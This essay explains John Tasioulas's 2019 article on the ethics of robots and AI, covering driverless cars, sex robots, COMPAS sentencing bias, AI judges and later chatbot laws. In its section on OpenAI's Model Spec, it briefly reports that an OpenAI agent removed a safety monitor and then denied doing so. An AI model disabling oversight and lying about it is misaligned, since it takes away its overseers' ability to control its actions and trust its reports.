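# John Tasioulas's "First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence"

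## The paper, its five questions and its reception

*First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* is a survey article by the moral and legal philosopher John Tasioulas, published in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in 2019. Tasioulas sorts the moral questions that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) raise under five headings. He devotes most of the article to two: whether a machine does a worthwhile job well and without wronging anyone, and what people gain or lose when a machine replaces a human being, however well it performs. He thought philosophers had not yet given replacement the sustained attention it deserved.

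In 2019 Tasioulas worked at King's College London, where, according to the University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas* profile, he held the chair of politics, philosophy and law and directed the Yeoh Tiong Lay Centre, which covers the same subjects. His research covered human rights, the rule of law and the philosophy of punishment, and criminal sentencing is one of the article's main examples. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported the work with a grant. It also hosts the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Tasioulas criticises in the article as partly truistic and partly vague. He also wrote a condensed version, "AI and Robot Ethics", for *Ethics and the Contemporary World*, a Routledge collection edited by David Edmonds.

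### Robots and AI as they stood in 2019

Tasioulas takes his definition of "robot" from a 2017 UNESCO report. A robot can move around, sense its surroundings and act on them, and communicate through a computer interface or by speech. It is also autonomous, meaning that it acts without direct external control. For "artificial intelligence" he uses the definition given by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, who called it the science of making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. Tasioulas abbreviates robots and AI together as "RAIs", a label that also covers a lot of software without a body, such as programs that screen job applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines AI more widely, as any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals, whether or not a person would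 need intelligence for the task. Minsky's comparison with people suits Tasioulas because he is mostly interested in machines that take over roles people have filled.

General AI, in Tasioulas's usage, would match or exceed a broad range of human intellectual abilities. Narrow AI does so only for a limited set of tasks, such as driving, translation or medical diagnosis. He also distinguishes RAIs by how their programs work. A top-down algorithm, like those in some tax-return software, follows rules its makers fixed in advance, so people can predict its behaviour with confidence. A bottom-up algorithm learns from experience and revises itself. His example is the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Atari games and found ways of scoring in Breakout that surprised its programmers.

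Tasioulas's alternative names for the two kinds, "deterministic" and "stochastic", confuse chance with unpredictability. A trained neural network can give the same output for the same input every time and still surprise the engineers who built it. His arguments rely on the difficulty of foreseeing what such a machine will do and of finding out afterwards why it did it.

A bottom-up robot is autonomous in the sense that it can act without human direction and in ways that people cannot readily predict. Tasioulas denies that it has *rational autonomy*, the capacity to weigh reasons and choose one's own ultimate goals, which some philosophers consider the basis of the special dignity of human beings. He wrote that the systems of 2019 recognised patterns and relations among symbols but could not yet understand what the symbols stood for.

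The rest of his description of the technology predates the public's use of chatbots built on large language models. He wrote that driverless cars were due on the roads within a decade, and repeated an estimate that they could cut traffic accidents, which killed more than a million people a year, by up to 90 per cent. By his account, machines already surpassed doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, computers made most decisions in the stock market, and many job applicants were rejected without any human having read their application. Tasioulas classed all the significant recent progress as narrow AI. He thought general AI lay "at best in the very remote future" and that no realistically foreseeable RAI came anywhere near rational autonomy. He therefore tried to keep to present and near-term cases, but what he says about machines as persons and rulers relies on that forecast, which developments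 since then have seriously challenged.

### One car, five headings

The headings are functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects, and threats. Their initials spell FIRST, which also describes the paper's focus on first-order questions about what is right or wrong in using RAIs. Second-order questions concern the procedures a society should use to settle such matters, including standards of transparency or democratic accountability. Tasioulas mostly sets these aside, but under functionality he worries about secret algorithms, and under inherent significance he suggests that people sentenced by a machine should at least be able to learn the basis of the decision.

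A driverless car, one of Tasioulas's examples, must meet four conditions to be functional. It must (a) achieve a worthwhile goal, here taking passengers where they want to go, (b) do so effectively, with a reliable degree of success, (c) do so efficiently, without undue expenditure of resources, and (d) operate in a morally appropriate way. The last condition means that the way the car works must not inherently violate moral norms, whatever its designer intended. A car that took passengers home reliably and efficiently but recorded their private conversations would meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. "Functional" is therefore an evaluative term rather than a neutral engineering one, and a machine that commits fraud flawlessly is not functional because its goal is not worthwhile.

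Moral appropriateness raises hard cases, such as when an oncoming truck threatens a self-driving car's passenger and the car can escape only by swerving towards other people. Tasioulas cites research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most people agreed that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a greater number of bystanders, yet most would rather ride in a car that always saves its passenger. He infers that the correct answer may not matter in practice, because too few people would buy the self-sacrificing car to make it worth producing. This inference depends on manufacturers being free to choose which kind to sell. A legislature could impose one rule on every self-driving car, although buyers who disliked the rule might then keep their ordinary cars, which would delay the safety gains.

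Tasioulas thinks that because lives are at stake, society may demand that self-driving cars drive at least as well as humans, and perhaps significantly better, whereas a cleaning robot may do its job adequately while being a little worse than a person. The standard also depends on whether the machine is compared with what people actually do or with what they are capable of. A car may be safer than the drivers now on the road but less safe than people would be if they always drove sober, rested and attentive. Tasioulas gives the example of robot tutors and physicians, which may be worth having where people have no access to human ones, even if the machines are decidedly inferior.

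Inherent significance is what people gain or lose simply because a machine rather than a human performs a task. An elderly person who needs help with bathing, for example, may gain by feeling less embarrassed with a robot carer. Tasioulas worries most about unpredictable, bottom-up systems and about decisions that require a personal evaluation of somebody, such as what they deserve. He does not discuss driving under this heading, but by those criteria it should matter little whether a human drives. Planning a route or braking for a cyclist involves no judgment of anyone's merit, and driving seems closer to cancer diagnosis, where he thinks accuracy may be all that counts, than to criminal sentencing. The swerving car fits this conclusion less well, since a machine then decides who bears a risk of death.

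On rights and responsibilities, Tasioulas doubts that an artefact people create for their own ends has the inherent value that moral rights require. For a car, the practical issue is who is responsible for the damage it causes. The UNESCO report groups self-driving cars with autonomous weapons, as bottom-up robots that can harm people, and recommends considering where human beings should keep meaningful control. Tasioulas finds this plausible, if rather vague. He is firmer about "traceability", the requirement that investigators be able to determine what caused a RAI to behave as it did. Without an adequate way to meet it, he finds it hard to justify permitting the machine. This is a severe demand for a driving system that learns from data. Read strictly, it could keep a car off the road because its makers cannot explain its crashes, even if it kills far fewer people than human drivers do,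 a trade-off Tasioulas does not examine.

Side-effects are consequences that are not part of the machine's goal, even if everyone can foresee them. For example, driverless cars may put taxi drivers out of work, though nobody designs them for that purpose. Tasioulas says that drivers, doctors and pilots may lose the skills they need in emergencies. Side-effects can also be good, such as more time for leisure and personal relationships.

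Threats come from machines built for malign purposes and from useful machines that somebody subverts. Tasioulas gives no driving example, but the methods he mentions, false data and hacking, could both be used against a car. An attacker could alter the road signs that its cameras read or take over the steering remotely. He regards governments as perhaps the chief source of such threats, and a government that wanted to watch its citizens could use cars that log every journey.

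Tasioulas concedes that the boundaries between the headings are not always sharp. The headings also affect one another. A RAI may have to outperform people to make up for lost jobs or exposure to sabotage, so the standard of driving that society should demand depends partly on side-effects and threats. The scheme has no method for weighing these considerations. Its merit is coverage, because a reader can ask the same five questions about any machine. It also gives the replacement of a human being its own heading, which the list of themes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lacks. That entry sorts the field by problem area, including privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction and employment, which makes it easier to find the literature on a known problem.

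### Law, social morality and private choice

All these questions arise on at least three levels. One is law, the public standards that a state enacts and enforces, if necessary with fines and imprisonment. Legislators have to decide whether driverless cars need special traffic laws and how the rules on insurance and accident liability apply to them. Some matters call for treaties, and Tasioulas gives the example of a ban on autonomous weapons.

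Another level is social morality, the standards that people absorb in childhood and uphold through criticism and informal pressure. Tasioulas suggests that law would work much less well without it. A society might, for example, come to disapprove of sleeping at the wheel of a car that still needs supervision, regardless of the traffic code. The remaining level is the choices made by individuals and by associations such as companies, universities and professional bodies. These individuals and associations cannot leave everything to law and custom, which may lag behind the technology, be defective, or leave the decision to them by design.

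The same conduct can be judged differently at different levels. Tasioulas uses sex robots to illustrate how an act may be morally mistaken even though the law should permit it. He also worries that companies' own codes of ethics will overshadow democratically enacted laws, but he recognises that leaving the matter to legislators may not solve the problem, because the same companies have enough political influence to shape legislation in their interests. He offers no general formula for combining the levels, though he insists on common standards where a problem demands the same solution in every country.

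Tasioulas also rejects the assumption, which he finds in many codes, that only a short list of values applies to AI. A code that names dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity could just as well name charity or respect for the natural environment. RAIs may engage the whole range of human values, and the five headings are places to look for them. This approach is harder to apply than a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Union policy document that sets out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. A company can check a product against those seven but not against every human value, and Tasioulas gives little guidance on where to begin. However, his approach guards against a machine that meets every requirement on a list but does wrong in a way the drafters never considered.

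Tasioulas also thinks moral standards can change. If RAIs made it much easier to predict epidemics, he argues, some forms of digital surveillance that once violated the right to privacy might no longer do so. He distinguishes this from the claim that privacy is dead because nobody can reliably prevent intrusions, since new benefits and dangers can give people reason to revise a standard but the ease of breaking it cannot.

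### Reception and later work

Evidence of the article's influence is thin. PhilArchive, an open repository of philosophy papers, added *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* on 2 July 2019 and has since counted 1,592 downloads, 161 of them within a single six-month period. A download reveals nothing about whether the reader used or disputed the article, however, and the PhilArchive record includes no citation count. (It lists the pages as 61–95, while the PDF runs from 49 to 83, so references to the article may not agree.)

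The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the field has "no authoritative overviews", yet its bibliography, which includes works from 2020, lists nothing by Tasioulas. One omission so soon after publication does not show how philosophers later received the article. It remains unclear how many works cite it, what share of them do so only in passing, and whether any reply directly to its arguments. Later writing on robot lovers, killer robots or legal personality for machines is not evidence of the article's reception, because those debates were under way before 2019 and Tasioulas cites earlier contributions to each of them.

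In 2020 Tasioulas became the first director of the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. His TEDxAthens speaker biography, *John Tasioulas*, lists both this post and his Oxford chair in ethics and legal philosophy. Edward Harcourt later succeeded him as director.

Tasioulas developed themes from the article in two later works. In the *Daedalus* essay "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022), he argues against preference-based utilitarianism and for an ethics that includes many values, in which procedures matter as well as outcomes and participation is central to human well-being. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), a chapter based on a 2021 lecture in Vienna, he argues that replacing human judges with AI would make legal decisions less explainable and decision-makers less answerable, and would weaken the reciprocity between officials and citizens,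 even if the AI's rulings conformed to the law.

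## Robot partners and the limits of law and ethical codes

Tasioulas would leave adults legally free to use a robot as a sexual partner, out of respect for their autonomy, even if they have strong moral reasons not to. He suggests there may also be good reasons to cultivate a social morality against the practice. Without banning it, legislators could then restrict the sale and public display of sex robots through zoning, taxes, age limits and advertising rules, much as they restrict cigarettes and gambling.

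The comparison with cigarettes and gambling is weaker than it looks. Governments can justify those restrictions by pointing to disease, addiction and debt, which people can recognise as harms without disapproving of smokers or gamblers. If the only complaint against sex robots were that they make poor partners, a tax on them would penalise people for a choice that the law claims to respect. Existing disapproval cannot justify such a tax either, because Tasioulas refers to good reasons for cultivating a norm, and a society might lack those reasons even if its members strongly disapprove.

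### What a robot partner lacks

Tasioulas bases his own objection to robot partners on an ideal of romance. Lovers value each other as ends and not simply as means, partly because each can freely return the other's affection. A robot partner is an instrument in a role that belongs to a person, and he thinks the word "user" reveals this. He imagines a society in which many people prefer robots because they can program them to their own specifications and avoid the friction and betrayal that come with another independent mind. These people might well be happier, but their robots would still be instruments. Tasioulas compares someone who prefers robot friends to a middle-aged man whose best friend is still his childhood teddy bear.

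Tasioulas thinks it is too quick to dismiss the objection to robot partners as mere disgust, because he can name what is missing from the relationship. Dating a humanoid robot is arguably on a continuum with a romantic attachment to a smart fridge. A critic may compare the objection to the revulsion racists and homophobes feel at mixed-race and same-sex couples, which carries no moral weight. But two men can love each other freely, so the homophobe has no comparable loss to point to.

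This reply supports the claim that something is missing, but not that anyone acts wrongly by doing without it. People who live alone may also go without romantic reciprocity, and nobody thinks them immoral for it. Tasioulas concedes that a robot may be the only partner realistically available to some people, that other benefits may make up for the loss, and that respect for free choice may settle the matter even where the relationship is deeply deficient. Harm to others would be a stronger objection. In discussing side-effects, he suggests that people who spend their lives with machines that serve their desires may start to treat one another as instruments too. He offers no evidence for this prediction, but if it is true, it justifies taxes and zoning better than the lack of reciprocity does.

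### Laws on AI companions by late 2026

American lawmakers have since had to deal with artificial companions, mostly chatbots, and have concentrated on children. By July 2026 twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve categories of chatbot feature for minors and requires providers to check users' ages. Companies may not offer under-18s chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or hold sexually explicit conversations. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $25,000. California's September legislation relies more on supervising companies, which must publish annual child-safety risk assessments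 and submit to independent audits. It also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

New York's age limit is the sort of restriction Tasioulas had in mind, but Hochul defended it mainly as protection from harm. She read out a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She came closer to Tasioulas's concern when she said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pose as their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends. Such rules are hard to draft because a chatbot may use the same words to comfort a lonely teenager as to make that teenager dependent on it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's prohibitions are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary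 responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

### Asimov, Asilomar and the European Union

The best-known code for robots, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, also relies on a loosely defined term, "harm". The first law, as given in his science-fiction collection *I, Robot* (1950), forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Tasioulas imagines a robot bodyguard that injures an assassin while protecting an innocent person. The robot has damaged the assassin's interests but has not obviously wronged him, a distinction lawyers draw between *damnum* (loss) and *injuria* (wrong). If "harm" means any loss, the bodyguard breaks the first law whether it injures the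 assassin or stands by. If "harm" means a wrong, the contradiction disappears, but the robot's makers then need an account of what people are entitled to, which Asimov's laws do not contain.

Tasioulas doubts even the rule that a robot must never wrong anyone. He thinks that when a self-driving car has to choose between its passenger and bystanders, any plausible answer will permit a wrong to somebody. This seems too strong, because if the car stays in its lane and an oncoming truck kills the passenger, the truck driver may have wronged the passenger without the car doing so. But he is right that a programmer who accepts the rule still has to work out what counts as a wrong.

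Tasioulas finds similar faults in the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. He considers the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime close to a truism. Another principle, that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, commits nobody to any particular distribution. Calling the safety principle a truism is a little unfair, because the drafters also want safety to be verifiable, which is very hard to achieve for systems that their own makers do not fully understand. But they add "where applicable and feasible", so a company can always claim that verification was not feasible.

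Tasioulas has a deeper objection to the principle that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should serve only "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity. He thinks this conflates what many people believe to be valuable with what would in fact benefit everyone. A survey could establish only the first, and a majority may share an ideal that is ruinous for a minority. But the drafters joined the two phrases with "and", so a more generous reader could treat them as separate conditions. The requirement that ideals be widely shared would then restrain any small group that felt certain it knew what was good for humanity.

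The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) appeal to law instead, and give human rights law a foundational role. Tasioulas notes that human rights law omits some things that matter, such as environmental values, that it tends not to bind companies directly, and that some of its provisions bind only the states that have ratified the relevant treaty. Even a complete and universal body of human rights law would not satisfy him, because people make such law and can make it badly. They therefore need moral standards to judge it, including a moral conception of human rights. This is a good argument against treating the legal text as final, but it has less force against using the text as a starting point. The Commission's own wording, which calls fundamental rights the "most promising foundations" for identifying principles, is compatible with that use.

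### Crowds and companies as authors

Some engineers would replace this drafting with crowd-sourcing, which means asking large numbers of people what they think is right. Tasioulas believes this would reduce ethics to a branch of public relations. Polls measure opinions, which can be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) points out that people's preferences may reflect racism, false information or adaptation to oppression. Polls can also fail to give a usable answer. For example, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but did not want to ride in one, which left programmers with incompatible instructions. Surveys still have other uses, such as helping designers notice considerations they have missed or helping legislators foresee that people will evade a rule.

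Companies are also likely to write codes. Although Tasioulas worried about their influence over both codes and laws, he accepted in 2019 that rapid change might justify firms at the forefront in writing their own codes. He was harsher in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023), a lecture given at Windsor Castle. There he accuses the industry of promoting the false idea that ethics means self-regulation to ward off enforceable rules, partly by publishing abstract principles and hiring in-house ethicists. He says that critics who dismiss AI ethics as toothless have accepted the industry's definition. On his broader definition, a legislature makes an ethical judgment when it prohibits facial recognition, as does a person deciding whether to buy a robot companion for an elderly mother. New York's chatbot law is some evidence that legislators can still restrict what these companies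 sell, although child safety is probably the easiest ground for doing so.

### Could a machine be a moral expert?

If written rules are so unreliable, machines with good moral judgment might work better. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen argued in 2015 that "artificial ethical agents" could help people make difficult moral decisions, or even make the decisions for them, because such agents would be extremely fast, draw on huge databases and have no selfish motives. UNESCO's 2017 report on robots was sceptical, and Tasioulas traces this scepticism to two ideas. The first is that moral situations vary endlessly, and perhaps no algorithm can be sensitive to all the differences that matter. The second is that sound moral reasoning may depend on emotion, as when fear makes a person grasp that a threat calls for urgent action. A being that does not share human consciousness and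 the human way of life may be incapable of such responses. Tasioulas finds some support for the second idea in research suggesting that emotion runs throughout the brain's architecture and is not a separate module.

Tasioulas thinks that whether a machine could become a moral sage depends partly on which theory of morality is correct. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. If they are right, moral expertise consists largely of predicting consequences and adding them up, and machines seem likely to acquire it. They seem unlikely to do so if morality instead requires judgment in context, informed by emotion and responsive to many values.

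In the 2023 lecture, Tasioulas rejects utilitarianism partly because human beings can neither calculate the consequences of every option nor set aside their own interests for the overall good. This is a poor argument against a utilitarian machine, which might be able to do both. Another of his arguments does apply to such a machine. If enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat a few Christians, a utilitarian could conclude that this was morally required, and a machine that calculated faster would reach the same conclusion.

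Moral theory and machine expertise are also less closely linked than Tasioulas suggests. A utilitarian machine would still need a way to compare one person's suffering with another's, however fast it was. And if morality requires judgment in context, a machine might learn some of that judgment from examples. Tasioulas himself describes a system that extrapolates from a vast number of past decisions by legal experts, and he cites the philosopher Regina Rini's proposal that people should raise robots as they raise children. In the lecture he defines an algorithm as a procedure in which no step calls for judgment. Chatbots fit that definition, yet they handle tone and context far better than programs with hand-written rules did, so mechanical steps can produce subtle results.

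The argument from emotion is harder to answer. Much depends on whether a moral expert has to feel empathy or only reliably notice what an empathetic person would. Noticing may be enough for an adviser, but it seems not to be enough for a friend or for whoever decides a defendant's fate. This is why Tasioulas can treat the right to a human decision as separate from machine competence.

### Many values and the need for agreement

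In a 2022 essay, Tasioulas extends his criticism of short lists to the hope of finding one master value. He argues that trustworthiness cannot be that value, because a system deserves trust only if it complies with more basic values, which people must know before they can tell whether it does. Human rights cannot be that value either, because AI affects the environment in ways that matter apart from their effect on people, and because nobody has a right to certain important goods, such as mercy. Fairness is also too narrow. Even if engineers made a facial recognition system equally accurate for every skin colour, citizens would still have to decide whether its use violated their privacy.

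These values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every option. Teaching may suit somebody better than surgery without being the best career for them, because several others may be no worse. Programmers who want a machine to find the optimal choice may therefore be looking for something that does not exist. Legislators can still choose a rule by vote without making a moral mistake when several are acceptable and none is best.

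The best reply to Tasioulas is that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, so a company, a regulator and a court cannot coordinate on the full range of human values. They need a text that people can accept for different reasons and that somebody can enforce. The political philosopher John Rawls went further and argued that, because of such disagreement, beliefs about ethical truth should not serve as premises in political justification. Iason Gabriel explored a similar approach to AI in 2020. Tasioulas answers that the respect owed to people who disagree is itself an ethical matter, so nobody can avoid taking a stand on ethical truth. He is right, but the practical need for an enforceable text remains. A lawyer can believe that human rights law is open to moral criticism and still want courts to apply it.

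Tasioulas had already offered part of a compromise in 2019, when he wrote that supporters of rival moral theories can agree on a core of basic standards, even if they justify and sometimes interpret those standards differently, so engineers need not wait for philosophers to settle on one theory. He did not say which standards belong to the core.

The United Nations Human Rights Council has since tried to spell some of them out in Resolution 63/15, adopted on 6 October 2026. It is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. Yuval Shany, who welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways, summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it, and the Council adopted it without a vote, so governments with very different moral outlooks can evidently agree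 on a text. The resolution also covers more ground than Tasioulas's criticism of human rights law would suggest. Alongside privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, it mentions labour standards, cultural diversity and the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. But it treats environmental damage as a threat to a human right, so the loss of a species that nobody would miss could still go unaddressed, as Tasioulas's argument implies.

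Agreeing to the resolution also committed states to little. Council resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, and this one calls on governments to take "appropriate measures" that suit their national circumstances. New York's law carries penalties, but it applies in only one U.S. state and protects only one age group. Neither is yet the widely agreed and enforceable standard that the reply to Tasioulas requires.

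OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is a better test of Tasioulas's own position, because its latest version leaves more to the models' judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

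This is closer to Tasioulas's pluralism than a code with one master value would be, but OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Faithfulness, like trustworthiness in his account, is only as good as the purpose it serves, so much of the moral guidance has to come from the other four values, which must also be weighed against one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values frequently conflict and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious on several grounds, which teaches a model little about hard cases. He regards the Spec as still a set of rules for action, unlike the constitution that OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue.

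OpenAI also does not want its models to act as machine sages. Under the new Spec, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to obey only those instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality" on a very broad scale. This is a company's version of the argument from disagreement, and Tasioulas's answer to Rawls applies to it, because deference to users is itself a moral position and OpenAI decides where that deference ends.

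OpenAI has invited the public to say where it disagrees with the new balance, but the company will decide what to do with the replies. It admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before publication, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. New Yorkers who think a chatbot has broken the state's new law will be able to complain to the attorney general, who can seek a fine.

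## Sentencing and hiring decided by machine

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Tasioulas considers it a particularly egregious case of algorithmic bias. He reports that it was 70 per cent accurate, but that it was twice as likely to wrongly rate an offender as high risk if the offender was black, and twice as likely to wrongly rate an offender as low risk if the offender was white.

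His source is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study by journalists at a non-profit American newsroom. They compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the county's later criminal records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend (a "flag", for short) and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts give these rates:

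| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those COMPAS flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

The table supports the racial disparity, if "twice" means "nearly twice", but 70 per cent is too high, because COMPAS classified 4,716 of the 7,214 defendants correctly, or about 65 per cent. Tasioulas also presents COMPAS as a sentencing tool, whereas ProPublica examined pretrial scores, which Broward County used mainly to decide whom to release. The difference matters to his argument because he thinks bail leaves more room for prediction than sentencing does, since a sentence expresses far more moral condemnation.

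According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 per cent to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changes the tool's accuracy or its rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. But if those error rates stay the same, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended falls from 61 per cent to about 52 per cent.

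### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

A defender of COMPAS can point to the table's second row, which shows that flagged black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. But this kind of equality can itself produce unequal error rates.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in a higher-risk group reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in a lower-risk group. A tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, which is 30 people in the higher-risk group and 24 in the lower-risk one. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, so it must flag 50 people in the higher-risk group and 40 in the lower-risk one. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the higher-risk group (40 per cent) and 16 of the 60 in the lower-risk group (27 per cent).

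The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the general relationship in a 2017 paper on risk scores. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is then:

*s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *p* differs between two groups while *s* and *v* are the same, the false alarm rates must differ, unless they are zero. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores. The gap in Broward County was wider than in the example, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72 per cent) than of white ones (52 per cent).

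Tasioulas traces algorithmic bias to training data that leave out minorities or record past discrimination. Unequal error rates do not prove that the data were at fault, since a tool with perfect data would also produce them if the groups reoffended at different rates. But the Florida records count arrests, so if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the recorded difference comes from policing, and a tool that sends more police there will widen it. Tasioulas describes this vicious cycle, which is consistent with the mathematics of error rates. Even with cleaner data, a court would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most to it.

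Tasioulas also raises an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. The tool scores a person based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved, and he suggests that respect for a person's autonomy may require attention to that person's own words and deeds. Nobody chooses their age, for example, but ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, even after allowing for criminal history. Human judges also generalise, for instance by treating a steady job as a sign that somebody will stay out of trouble, but a defendant can argue with a judge about whether the generalisation fits.

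### What a good machine would leave out

Tasioulas thinks people may still lose something even if a program meets all the conditions of functionality at least as well as the average recruiter or judge. He draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, for whom a common nature helps human beings understand one another, with or without words. It also supports a solidarity that leads them to condemn treating any of them as a mere tool. And it is part of how they see themselves, as beings who choose their own ends, unlike an artefact, which has a purpose that somebody else gave it.

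Tasioulas describes a long-term unemployed person who applies for jobs for months or years without a human ever reading an application. He quotes a newspaper report about a 24-year-old who took four or five automated screening tests a week and was often rejected instantly. Some providers delay the rejection email, presumably because they expect applicants to care whether a person spent time on the decision and want them to think one did.

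Tasioulas admits that the worry is hard to pin down. A recruiter who glances at an application for ten seconds shows the applicant little solidarity, and no employer owes every applicant a hearing. The case is stronger when almost every employer uses such software, because a person can then be shut out of working life without anyone considering them. Tasioulas suggests that human recruiters might read a random sample of applications. This could expose faults in the program, but most applications would still go unread by a human.

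Sentencing is a better case, because a court uses force against the person it judges. A human judge can understand the offender's plight, weigh the reasons and take responsibility for the result, and the offender can demand to know those reasons. A human judge can also show mercy. Often no sentence is uniquely right. If anything between two and three years would be justified, a judge who hopes that the offender has repented may choose two. Tasioulas regards this as a kind of gift from one person to another, which expresses the judge's values and character, and a machine has no character to express.

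But another offender who is just as guilty and just as sorry may come before a sterner judge and serve an extra year. Tasioulas knows that some people value consistency above everything else, and his later argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* gives them more support. There he accepts, for the sake of argument, that such differences detract from the rule of law, and he treats mercy as a separate value. He also observes that sentencing guidelines can make repentance a reason for leniency. This weakens his earlier argument, since a machine might apply such a guideline. The offender would then serve a year less, even though the machine could not give the shorter sentence as a gift.

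Tasioulas makes only modest claims about the human factor, and doubts that it matters in cancer diagnosis. In criminal sentencing, he finds it understandable to value a human decision even if sentences become less sound overall, but he allows that the benefits of robot judges might outweigh the loss. He leaves open whether the human factor is one reason among others or the basis of a human right. He would often prefer machines to assist people rather than replace them.

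That compromise may not work for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The UNESCO report rejects them on the ground that letting a machine decide whether to kill someone is an affront to human dignity. Tasioulas shares the concern but does not treat it as conclusive. He points out that close human supervision of these weapons could cancel their military advantages.

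### Following the law or merely matching it

In the later chapter, Tasioulas adopts a "thin" conception of the rule of law, which should favour the machine. It requires only formal and procedural qualities, such as clear, stable and public rules and officials who follow them, and leaves out democracy, human rights and mercy. A program that is never tired, frightened or corrupt seems well suited to applying rules.

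Two writers Tasioulas discusses would assess AI judges by their results. The American law professor Eugene Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying their methods.

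Tasioulas replies that a decision can conform to a rule even if no one complied with the rule in making it. A decision conforms if it matches what the rule requires, however it was reached. A judge complies by treating the rule as a reason and being guided by it. Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If it decided cases, its rulings might usually match the law, but a litigant could lose because of the firm he had hired.

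Tasioulas thinks this matters because the rule of law exists to respect rational autonomy. People take the law into account when they decide what to do, and they rely on officials to apply that same law afterwards. A court therefore owes them an explanation, in terms of the law, that they can understand and that justifies the ruling. A statistical correlation cannot provide that justification. The reasons given must also have played a part in producing the decision. Volokh would accept reasons that merely support the result, but Tasioulas suspects that these are "fool's gold".

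Human judges probably don't always meet this last requirement. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that the requirement sets a double standard. Upbringing and mood influence judges in ways that their judgments never mention, and litigants still contest the stated reasons. This argument is a fair defence of a machine whose stated reasons reliably track its decisions, but not of one that produces a respectable but false reason for a ruling based on the litigant's postcode.

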